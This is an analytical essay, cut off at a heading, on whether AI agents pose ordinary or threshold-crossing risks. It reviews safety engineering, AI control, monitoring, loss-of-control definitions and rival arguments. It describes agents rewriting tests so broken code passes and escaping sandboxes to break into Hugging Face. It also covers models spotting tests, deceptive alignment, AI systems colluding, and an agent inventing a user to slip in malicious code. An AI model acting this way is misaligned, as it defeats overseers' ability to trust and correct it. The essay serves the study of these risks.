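# The argument that agentic AI risks are ordinary technology risks at larger scale

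## Agents, safety engineering and the question in dispute

In the debate over AI safety, supporters of the ordinary-risk view hold that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, enlarge dangers already familiar from software, finance and industry, and that existing remedies will keep working if people extend them. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who revised it in September 2026 after a run of incidents with agents. Opponents hold the threshold view, that beyond some level of capability, agents pose a danger that the remedies for familiar risks cannot contain.

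### What an agent is

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts chatbots, which answer a question and wait for the next one, with agents, which can run on their own for minutes or hours, calling other programs and revising their work as results come in. Both are built on a language model. To make an agent, developers add software called scaffolding, which gives the model tools such as a web browser, a terminal for typing commands to a computer, and a store of notes that serves as memory. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes the resulting loop. At each step, the model produces either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. The scaffolding runs the requested tool and adds the output to the text the model reads before the next step.

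The field has no standard definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of products on the market, counted a system as an agent if it could reliably make three tool calls from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes goals and reduced human oversight. In what follows, an agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little human direction between steps.

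A pipeline repair illustrates the loop. (A pipeline is a chain of programs in which each one takes the output of the one before.) The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) includes an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which describes Claude diagnosing a fault in a pipeline, fixing it, testing the fix and asking an engineer whether to deploy it. Such a job goes roughly as follows. The engineer tells the agent in a sentence or two that the pipeline has stopped and asks it to find out why. The agent opens the log files, finds the stage where errors begin and reads the code for that stage. If the most likely cause is, for example, that an earlier program has changed its date format, the agent runs a small command to check. If the guess is wrong, the error message becomes part of the text for the next step, and the agent keeps looking. Once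 a guess holds up, the agent edits the code and runs the tests, editing again if they fail. It then summarizes its work and asks for permission to deploy the fix.

The engineer may have seen none of the actions in between. Nothing in the loop itself stops the agent before deployment, since a deployment command is just another tool call. The agent stops there either because it lacks the password for the live system or because its training and instructions lead it to ask. Much of the dispute is about how reliable each of these two safeguards is.

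### What agents can do in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI, citing the company's next update, reports that by October agents finished 46% of delegated tasks worth two to four hours of human work without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks worth four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of that gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

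Agents' success rates vary widely around the averages. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in the same OpenAI data, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

The most widely cited outside measure is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long human experts take to complete tasks, and finds the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against two common misreadings. An eight-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run unattended. It also doesn't mean that an agent can replace a professional for a day, because the test tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. By May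 2026 agents were also nearing the limit of what the test could measure, and METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Exponential gains continued on work that a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

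It is unclear how well such benchmarks predict ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from benchmark scores with OpenAI's internal records and found that, at 80% reliability, the extrapolated task length was 33 times the recorded length. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, and part of the gap surely reflects messier tasks rather than weaker agents. But messy tasks are the relevant ones for judging how much an agent can do unsupervised, whether helpful or harmful.

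### Autonomy, speed and self-propagation

Most of the argument about risk concerns three features of agents. The first is autonomy, the extent to which an agent acts without a person choosing or approving its steps. Autonomy increases when people check in less often. It also increases when each person runs more agents, since someone running four at once is unlikely to read every command. The Rundown AI reported that in October, agents at OpenAI worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once.

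Speed matters because human reaction time does not improve. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. A two-minute approval step that barely delays a day's work becomes a serious nuisance when the work takes ten minutes.

Self-propagation can mean that an agent starts further agents or that it copies itself to other machines. Starting further agents is routine, and OpenAI includes "subagents" in its counts of how many agents a researcher has running. An agent that copies itself to other machines without authorisation is doing what a computer worm does.

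The ordinary-risk view relies on precedents. Autopilots act without step-by-step orders, trading programs act faster than their owners can intervene, and worms have spread across networks for decades. Proponents of the threshold view argue that none of these programs can work out what its safeguards are and plan around them.

### Safety engineering

Safety engineering is the established practice of designing systems and organisations so that people prevent faults, contain the ones that still occur, and learn from them. An airliner uses all the basic tools of safety engineering, and most of these tools have a plausible counterpart for the agent that repairs the pipeline.

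| Tool | In an airliner | For the repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth: several safeguards, so that harm requires all of them to fail | Two pilots, more than one engine, separate hydraulic systems | Tests, a second program that reviews the change, an engineer's approval |
| Least privilege: a program or person gets only the access its task needs | Passengers have no access to the cockpit | The agent can edit a copy of the code and has no password for the live system |
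| Safe failure: a fault leaves the system in a state that does little harm | On most airliners the landing gear can drop under its own weight if hydraulic power fails | If the agent crashes halfway, the old version stays in place |
| Monitoring: someone or something watches for signs of trouble | Instruments, stall warnings, air traffic control | A program reads each command and flags unusual ones |
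| Automatic cut-off: a device stops the process without waiting for a person | The autopilot disconnects when key sensor readings disagree | The session ends if the agent tries to reach a forbidden address |
| Incident investigation: people find the cause and change the design | Flight recorders, independent investigators, orders that apply to a whole fleet | Full logs, and a fix that applies to every agent with the same set-up |

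Defence in depth works best when safeguards fail independently. If each of three safeguards misses one fault in a hundred, and the misses are independent, all three miss the same fault one time in a million. If a single weakness defeats all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the figure is close to one in a hundred. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst in flight, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which the designers had counted on to back one another up. The industry responded to this false assumption with more engineering of the same sort, which included a shut-off valve to save some of the fluid after such a break.

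AI developers and their advisers already borrow these methods. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* gives the example of an airline's customer-support agent whose only tools are for looking up tickets and issuing refunds. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, recommends least privilege, monitoring, emergency plans and defence in depth in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training while it hardened its research environments and widened its monitoring. Bengio and colleagues explain that layers of safeguards are appealing because no combination of safeguards for AI is perfectly reliable.

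Safety engineering's traditional hazard analysis works best when accidents result from a broken part and the system behaves mostly predictably, has explicit and stable objectives, and does not learn. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out that AI may violate many of those conditions. They turn to a newer method from the same profession, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, map who or what controls each process, look for unsafe control actions, and trace how those could come about. The method can therefore identify possible accidents in which every part works as its designers intended. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues call it "an open question" whether the method extends to AI that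 matches or exceeds human ability across the board, and there can be no evidence yet.

### Misalignment, misuse and accident

Suppose the repair job ends badly. The agent may have confused two folder names and deleted live data, which is an accident, or what Apollo Research calls a "pure malfunction". A disgruntled employee may have told it to plant a hidden way into the system, which is misuse. Or the agent may have rewritten the tests so that broken code passes, because its training had rewarded passing tests. This is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended.

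Classifications differ on where misalignment belongs. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and place loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites another common scheme, in which misalignment is a separate category alongside misuse and structural risk. The choice matters because the categories call for different defences. Computer security is a separate discipline from reliability because human attackers, unlike accidents, look for gaps in safeguards. A misaligned system may also look for gaps in the safeguards around it.

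Two lines of work respond to this. Alignment aims to give a system the intended aims and dispositions, so that the repair agent asks before deploying even when it could go ahead. AI control uses limits, monitoring and ways to stop a system, all of which should work even if the system is misaligned. Keeping the password from the agent is a simple example. Apollo Research wants both, and argues that solving alignment would not be enough, since somebody would still have to show in advance that no other serious failure mode remained, which nobody has done for any complex technology.

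### Loss of control

The phrase "loss of control" has several meanings, and a careless choice among them can decide the dispute before any evidence is considered. Barrett and colleagues quote two official versions. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the phrase refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, it applies only when systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Under the second definition, an escape that staff know how to end does not count, however alarming it is. Chin and colleagues instead define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that people have been able to lose it for a very long time, with or without advanced AI.

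Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and proposed a scale for loss of control instead of a single definition. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but fall below the level at which the US government treats an event as national in scale. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction.

Here, a loss-of-control incident is an event in which an agent acts outside its authorised bounds and its operators fail to prevent or promptly stop it. The definition requires neither misalignment nor catastrophe. It covers all three of Apollo's degrees of loss of control when an agent is the cause, so each incident's severity must be stated separately.

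### A form of the question that evidence can answer

The common question of whether agents differ from earlier technology in degree or in kind is a poor one, because two people can agree on every fact and still answer it differently. Suppose an agent finds a flaw in its monitoring software in a minute, where a skilled human intruder would need a month. One observer calls that fast hacking, and another calls it something new. Neither label helps a company predict whether a better monitor would catch the agent next time.

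A more useful version asks whether, as capability grows, the same kinds of safeguard keep working when people enlarge and improve them, or whether some assumption behind them fails. "Same kind" has to mean the same principle (restrict access, add an independent layer, watch, stop, learn), or else every upgrade would count as a concession. By that standard, a move from older hazard analysis to the method that Barrett and colleagues favour is still safety engineering. The assumptions most at risk are these:

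- Safeguards fail for separate reasons. If the agent and the program that reviews its work come from the same model, one blind spot may defeat both.
- The system does not find gaps in its safeguards faster than people can close them.
- There is time to notice and respond.
- Small, visible failures come before large ones, so that investigators have something to learn from. This is the continuity hypothesis, the claim that dangerous behaviour will show itself in minor forms before it can do serious harm.

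Each of these can be tested, at least in part. Researchers can put successive models in the same restricted environment, record how often they escape, tighten the restrictions and repeat. If tightening keeps bringing the escape rate back down at an acceptable cost, that supports the ordinary-risk view. If each fix works for less time than the last, or one trick gets past several layers of restrictions, that supports the threshold view. A test without an escape is harder to interpret than one with an escape. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

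Safeguards can also fail because people stop applying them. Apollo Research expects economic and strategic pressure to push agents into higher-stakes settings with wider permissions, which would weaken the limits it recommends. If an agent does damage with a password nobody should have given it, the company failed to apply least privilege, and the incident is little evidence of whether least privilege works against capable agents. The ordinary-risk view still needs to address such failures, because it relies on institutions to put the remedies in place.

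## The case that agent risks are ordinary technology risks

### What "normal" means

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean "minor". They describe today's AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and argue that people should treat it as one. They think people can and should stay in charge of AI, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades.

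Some readers took the title "AI as Normal Technology" to mean that there was little to worry about. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but it would have hidden their disagreement with people who think AI is an exception to history. They wrote that nobody can predict a powerful technology's social effects from its design, and they pointed to AI companions and to the harm that flattering chatbots do to some users' mental health. They think this unpredictability makes AI a harder problem for institutions.

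Narayanan and Kapoor's claim covers a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, but not what comes after, which they consider as hard to foresee as electricity was at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They also exclude military AI. The guide separates their economic argument, which rests on slow adoption, from their safety argument, which rests on the claim that people can control AI without first solving alignment, so a reader can accept one without the other.

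The view that AI is a "normal" technology is partly advice, so damage at a company that ignored the advice does not refute the view. But anyone who predicts that AI will stay under control has to estimate how many companies will take the advice. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they were too confident on this point.

### The argument in six premises

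Narayanan and Kapoor call their essay the statement of a worldview and do not number its steps. Arranged as premises, the argument about risk looks like this:

1. Harm comes mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it.
2. What makes a system dangerous is its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, rather than its intelligence.
3. People and organisations decide how much power a system gets.
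4. Unreliable systems fail in early, low-stakes uses, before anyone trusts them with important ones.
5. People can control a capable system without sealing it off completely or approving its every step, for example by auditing and monitoring it.
6. The dangers are specific ones, such as computer intrusion or biological weapons, and each calls for its own defences.

If all six hold, an agent is another powerful and fallible system that organisations have to restrict, watch and correct, much as they already do with their other systems.

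### Deployment and the time it allows

The evidence for the premise about deployment is mostly historical. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of an AI method, the development of products that use it, the decision to adopt those products, and their spread through society. Factory owners needed nearly 40 years after the first central power station to get much productivity out of electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and their way of working. Self-driving cars took over two decades to improve through a loop of driving, collecting data and retraining. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, went through a similar loop in hours because losing a game of chess harms nobody.

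Where mistakes have serious consequences, the lag can be even longer. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. One of their examples, a sepsis prediction tool made by the health-records company Epic, shows why caution is reasonable. The tool did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

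This history matters for safety because a long chain between a new capability and its effects gives people many places to step in. Critics dispute how long the chain is. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters who expect much faster change, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and that hospitals are among the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The guide cites a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The surveys probably asked different questions, and neither describes late 2026, so neither supports a firm conclusion.

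A bigger problem with the premise is that developers run agents on real computers long before they release them. After agents broke out of tests during 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and evaluation. The premise would be easier to defend if it said that harm becomes possible once an agent has access to real systems, whether or not the developer has released it. But the evidence about factories and hospitals would no longer support this version, because a developer can connect a test agent to a network in an afternoon.

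### Power, and who grants it

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they care about power by comparing modern people with their distant ancestors. The biological differences are slight, yet modern people can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge, tools and technology. By this reasoning, a very capable AI system with few means of acting is less dangerous than a mediocre one with many. For example, a brilliant repair agent without the password to the live system can do less harm there than a clumsy agent that has it, provided the brilliant one cannot get the password some other way.

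They also deny that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, at least as people usually describe it. They argue that AI should be compared with people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two. Machines far outperform people at chess, where speed of calculation decides the game, but in their view few real tasks are like that. When a real task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow tool and people keep control of the whole. The AI Futures Project answers that comparisons of intelligence are murky only between near equals, and that nobody hesitates to call Mozart smarter than a tree shrew. That seems right, but the safety argument depends only on the more modest claim that capability does not turn into power by itself. Narayanan has continued to emphasize that claim since the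 incidents, and his October interview on The Ezra Klein Show is titled *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, loss of control happens when growing capability gives a system more power, and that power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop growing capability from bringing more power, so they work on the system's aims. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of that approach and would instead limit the system's power by restricting what it can reach and do.

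Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies will set limits on AI mainly because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can fill the gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety results, and it led the market. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax. Tesla was facing lawsuits, and its outcome was still open. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the safety records helped cause the commercial results. They may be right, but four companies are a small sample, and a car crash is unusually easy to trace to the car's maker. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue about what harm the products do, competition pushed companies towards riskier designs, and regulators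 were slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

The premise faces a harder test when an agent takes access that nobody gave it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Narayanan says that people should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and that safety should not rely on this being difficult. The limits then have to be outside the agent, such as passwords it lacks, networks it cannot reach and people who must sign off. According to the guide, many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. Keeping limits external is good advice for any company, but whether they actually are external depends on each company's computers and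 can change from week to week.

### Early failures and the continuity hypothesis

A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of a robot sent to a shop to get paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners would then switch it off and redesign it, and would not put it in charge of a factory. Organisations give a system more consequential work only after it has done well at less consequential tasks, so systems that misread instructions tend to fail early. This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning it is still uncertain whether the true risk is above zero.

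Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reach a similar conclusion through philosophy. They argue that an agent that pursues a command past the point of absurdity has reached the limits of its general intelligence, because a truly general intelligence would stop and question the command. If so, the paperclip story is inconsistent, because it describes a generally intelligent AI that never questions its command. It is less clear that this makes anyone safer, since a system that is poor at questioning a plan can still be excellent at breaking into computers.

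Early tests catch systems that fail openly, but they would miss what researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and they describe it as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They reason that advances in AI also improve lie detectors, that developers can examine a model's internals while the model cannot stop them, and that many defences lie outside the model. The first two points are predictions that detection will keep up with deception, but models are also improving at avoiding detection, since Bengio and colleagues report that they have become better at telling tests from real use.

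The premise about early failure rests on the continuity hypothesis, which holds that small, visible failures come before large ones. When Cotra asked Narayanan why anyone should expect so much warning, he gave three reasons. He thinks progress will be continuous by default, and that people can help keep it continuous by organising research well. He also thinks policy would be in a very bad position without the hypothesis, because demanding costly action against a danger with no advance signs has the same structure as demanding preparation for aliens who might land tomorrow.

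Of these points, only the expectation that progress will be continuous by default is a claim about what AI will do if left alone. The point about research is a good plan. The point about policy concerns what a government can justify, and it would hold even if the danger were real but gave no visible signs, in which case a government might be unable to justify a measure it badly needed.

Narayanan proposes a mechanism that he compares to an immune system. When weak models spread, people encounter small versions of a problem and build defences that can grow with the models. If a restriction contains every model and then fails, the first problem people encounter may be large. This is partly why he favours resilience over nonproliferation. Cotra worries that companies may use their best systems mainly internally, to speed up AI research, so that outsiders see few small failures before a large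 change. She also doubts that some AIs will reliably keep others in check, since misaligned systems could cooperate. Narayanan thinks companies will have to deploy their systems to learn, but he supports rules that would show outsiders what is happening inside the companies. He says that if no warning came, the most likely explanation would be that people had measured too little.

Kapoor and Narayanan count the incidents of 2026 as evidence for the hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. That is some evidence, but it is weaker than it looks, because any incidents in which agents hid their tracks well would not have become public and would be missing from the count.

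### Control without confinement or constant approval

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that discussions of control dwell on two extremes. In one, developers train the model to have good judgement and leave safety decisions to it. In the other, a person reviews every action. They expect such constant review to fail in practice, because the reviewer will either approve actions without properly checking them or slow the product so much that a less careful competitor wins. They also don't think people need a perfect way to contain a superintelligent AI, because they don't expect AI to become much more capable than people who have AI's help.

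Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations lie between those extremes. For the repair agent, auditing could mean testing it on deliberately broken pipelines before it works on a real one, and again every few months. A monitor could flag unusual commands so that the engineer doesn't have to review the rest. Every edit could be reversible, so that a bad fix takes only a few minutes to undo. The agent could learn to hand over decisions when it is unsure. A simpler and more predictable model could supervise it, and for the most delicate code, engineers could use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more such methods to appear as demand grows, and they predict that a rising share of human work will consist of controlling AI, in the way that much factory work now consists of watching machines.

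The evidence for this premise is mainly that the methods exist and have worked on other software. This gives engineers plenty to try, but it doesn't show how often a capable agent would get past the resulting safeguards. Monitoring is a particular worry, because a monitor that alerts an engineer only when something looks wrong will miss problems it can't recognise. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers moved quickly to tighten containment after agents reached real systems in the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with agents' capabilities.

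### Specific dangers, specific defences

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather list what an agent outside its operators' control might do than treat the loss of control as catastrophic in itself, as many people in AI safety do. They think that view assumes the list is endless. They put cyberattacks near the top of their own list, because agents can carry them out without human help, and they also want investment to address biological risks and risks from military AI.

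An advantage of this approach is that a defence against a specific danger can work whoever or whatever is attacking. A company that screens orders for dangerous biological materials can turn away a terrorist, a terrorist using a chatbot or a misaligned agent without knowing which one placed the order. Similarly, once a company repairs a software flaw, neither people nor AI agents can exploit it. The weakness of the approach is that somebody has to anticipate the danger. For dangers that nobody anticipates, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, a society's general capacity to absorb a shock and recover.

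### What the conclusion depends on

Some of the premises are not essential to the argument. Kapoor and Narayanan have already weakened their premise about deployment without changing their view, and they could also drop their doubts about the concept of intelligence.

The conclusion depends on the claim that people decide how much power a system gets. If agents could regularly obtain access that their operators had withheld, least privilege and cut-off switches would restrain only the agents too weak to get around them. The claim about who decides depends in turn on two of the argument's other premises. The first is that some workable form of control can enforce a decision to withhold access. The second is that a system's record is informative, since people use it to decide how much power to grant. An agent that did well because it recognised the tests would gain power through the process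 that Narayanan and Kapoor trust. The conclusion also depends on the premise about specific dangers, because no budget could cover defences against an endless list of them.

The AI Futures Project, which opposes this view, agrees that control is an important part of a safety plan while AI is near human level. It grants that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed at that level, but doubts that it will. The two sides therefore give much of the same advice for the present but disagree about how long it will be enough.

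### Why they distrust safety inside the model

Developers commonly try to prevent misuse by training a model to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this brittle and think the weakness is probably permanent, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. They describe an attacker who wants to break into a large company through one of its employees. The attacker finds employees who have revealed a lot about themselves on social media, writes each one a persuasive email and uses the login details that some of them give away. The attacker's own program joins these steps into an attack, and the model may receive only the request for a persuasive email, which could equally come from a marketing department.

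Giving the model access to a user's messages, files and search history might fix this by helping it guess the user's intentions, but it would violate the principle of least privilege. A program for writing emails would then hold private data it has no other use for, and anyone who broke into it would get that data too. Narayanan and Kapoor add that such designs give AI systems more access and more authority to make decisions, which is the kind of power the two writers most want to limit.

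Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences downstream of the model, where attacks reach their targets. Mail systems can filter suspicious messages, browsers can warn about fraudulent sites, operating systems can block unauthorised access, and employers can train their staff. People built these defences against human attackers over decades, and none depends on knowing who or what wrote a message. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want developers to abandon alignment training, which they credit with making models less offensive and more useful, and with deterring casual wrongdoers.

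The example is persuasive for a model that writes one email, but less so for an agent. They say that no task in the chain is malicious in itself, but logging in with stolen passwords surely is. An agent that carried out the whole chain would also have much of the context that the email-writing model lacks, including how the steps fit together. An attacker can still hide the pattern by dividing the work among several sessions, so part of the argument holds.

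The argument also doesn't carry over neatly to misalignment. An email-writing model lacks the information to determine what its user intends, but a repair agent that rewrites the tests so that broken code passes may have all the information it needs to determine that the engineer would object. In that case, a lack of context is no reason to think that training must fail. The case for outside defences does carry over, because a locked test folder stops the agent from rewriting the tests regardless of what causes it to try.

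### Two strengths of the view

People who call agent risks ordinary can mean two things. Many security practitioners mean that the necessary precautions already exist and that companies should use them. Kapoor and Narayanan now make the weaker claim that the problem is of a familiar kind but its solution for more capable agents is unfinished.

Horatau (2026), a security engineer, makes the stronger claim in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. OpenAI's agents had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, which Horatau sees more as a failure of security operations than as a sign of new AI capability. Engineers have struggled for over 30 years with sandboxes, the closed environments in which they run code they don't trust. They learned to assume that every sandbox will eventually fail and to put further barriers and monitoring around it. Horatau thinks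 OpenAI did not build with that assumption.

Official advice falls between the two positions. *CISA, Partners Offer Agentic AI Adoption Guidance* reports that cybersecurity agencies from several countries, including Britain and New Zealand, advise organisations to manage agent risks within their existing security frameworks. The agencies also say that agents' autonomy and interconnectedness bring new risks, including privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and gaps in accountability. Privilege escalation, in which a program or user gains rights that nobody meant to grant, is an old problem in computer security, while emergent behaviour has less precedent there.

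Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but disagree with them about what comes next. In their view, security for AI agents is "not a solved problem", and people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in doing so. They ask for research into better methods of control, work that turns known techniques into tools companies can readily use, and organisational changes that get companies to use them. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They share the safety community's sense of urgency, but expect an extra dollar to do more good if spent on control than on alignment.

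A year earlier, the guide had said that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. The authors still think that the same kinds of remedy can address the risks of agents and of earlier technology, but they no longer suggest that the remedies are nearly ready.

The two versions lead to different expectations. If known precautions are enough, a company that applies all of them should be able to contain its agents even as they improve, and a serious escape from such a company would count heavily against the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept such an escape as a sign that control research had fallen behind. Their version is more believable and harder to refute. They are "cautiously optimistic" that the right investments will let control keep pace, but after any failure a defender can say that the investment was too small. To rule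 out that defense, they would need to say in advance how much investment is enough and how many escapes they would expect from a company that had made it.

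## The case that capable agents cross a threshold

Kapoor and Narayanan expect control to keep pace with agents if people invest enough in it. Proponents of the threshold view think that at some point no amount of investment will be enough. Their most direct reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The same nonprofit published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years.

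The reply's central forecast is that within two to ten years AI will begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. The AI Futures Project thinks this process will end with models so capable that today's estimates of what AI cannot do will no longer matter. The group defends this forecast in other documents, so readers who reject the forecast will find parts of the reply irrelevant. The argument about control does not depend on this forecast, because it concerns what would follow if agents became far more capable than people, whenever that happened.

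### Control as a way to buy time

Humanity survives in one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, where a mediocre control system helps people last long enough to find something better. The AI Futures Project explains, with a comparison to spying, why it would not rely on such a system for longer.

The comparison starts from a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everybody else. A good password and some suspicion of strange emails will probably protect you from everybody else, but nothing will protect you from the Mossad, because if it can't break your encryption, it can replace your phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone.

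According to the AI Futures Project, simple defences work in ordinary security because defenders can rely on three assumptions. They can be sure that some of their allies are on their side, as Gmail can be sure that its spam filter isn't helping the spammers. Their attackers devote fewer resources to any one target than a state could. And the legal order survives the attack, so a hacker who escapes arrest still cannot abolish the victim's right to private data. A hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task, would violate all three assumptions. The program that checks its work might share its aims, it could concentrate enormous effort on one company, and if it won, nobody could take it to court.

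Intelligence agencies cannot make these assumptions either. The CIA no doubt has excellent computer security, but however good its security rules are, it still has to worry that its own employees might be Russian spies. It therefore has to care about loyalty, which is the counterpart of alignment. The AI Futures Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals to using encrypted web connections against the Mossad, and its own plan to trying to avoid making the Mossad want to kill anyone.

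The comparison shows that a plan built only on outside limits rests on assumptions that a hostile and much more capable agent could break. It makes a weaker case for putting alignment ahead of control. Agencies that vet their staff also apply the principle of least privilege, restricting each officer to the secrets the job requires, because vetting sometimes fails. A developer also has advantages over its agent that nobody has over the Mossad. It owns the computers the agent runs on, can read what goes in and out, and can put the same agent through thousands of staged temptations. Researchers in AI control already work without assuming they know which agents are friendly. The main disagreement is over how much these advantages help against an agent far more capable than its overseers, and the reply offers little on that question beyond the size of the gap.

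The reply gives a concrete example of Cotra's worry that misaligned systems could cooperate instead of keeping one another in check. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on AI systems to hold off the other, and the two sets of systems make a deal with each other. The AI Futures Project accepts that defence might be possible if only some of the systems were misaligned.

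### Evasion: an agent that can plan around its safeguards

"Sufficiently capable" has at least three meanings in this debate, each marking a different threshold. The comparison with spies is about evasion, the threshold at which an agent can work out what restrains it and plan a way around it.

Safeguards that stop almost every random fault can still fail against an agent that plans. Suppose there are ten million ways to take some harmful step, and ten of them get past every safeguard. A random fault has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting one of those ten. An agent that can search for them needs to find only one, so adding another safeguard helps only if it closes all ten or makes the search too difficult.

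Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, is among those who expect people to lose control of AI systems more intelligent than they are. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton said at a lecture series in Toronto that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and thought the real gap could be greater. The comparison leaves out most of the advantages that human overseers would have over the child. A company builds the environment its system runs in, can pause the system, and has access controls, logs and staff. Auditors do restrain traders who are cleverer than they are, but those traders are only slightly cleverer and fear prison.

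An agent can evade a particular safeguard without being superintelligent. Field recounts a case, also from the Toronto lectures, in which an agent under test invented a user to help persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The stronger threshold claim is that, beyond some level of capability, agents will get past every safeguard that people can build and afford. Researchers can partly test whether ordinary safeguards hold against such agents.

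### Pace: research that outruns institutions

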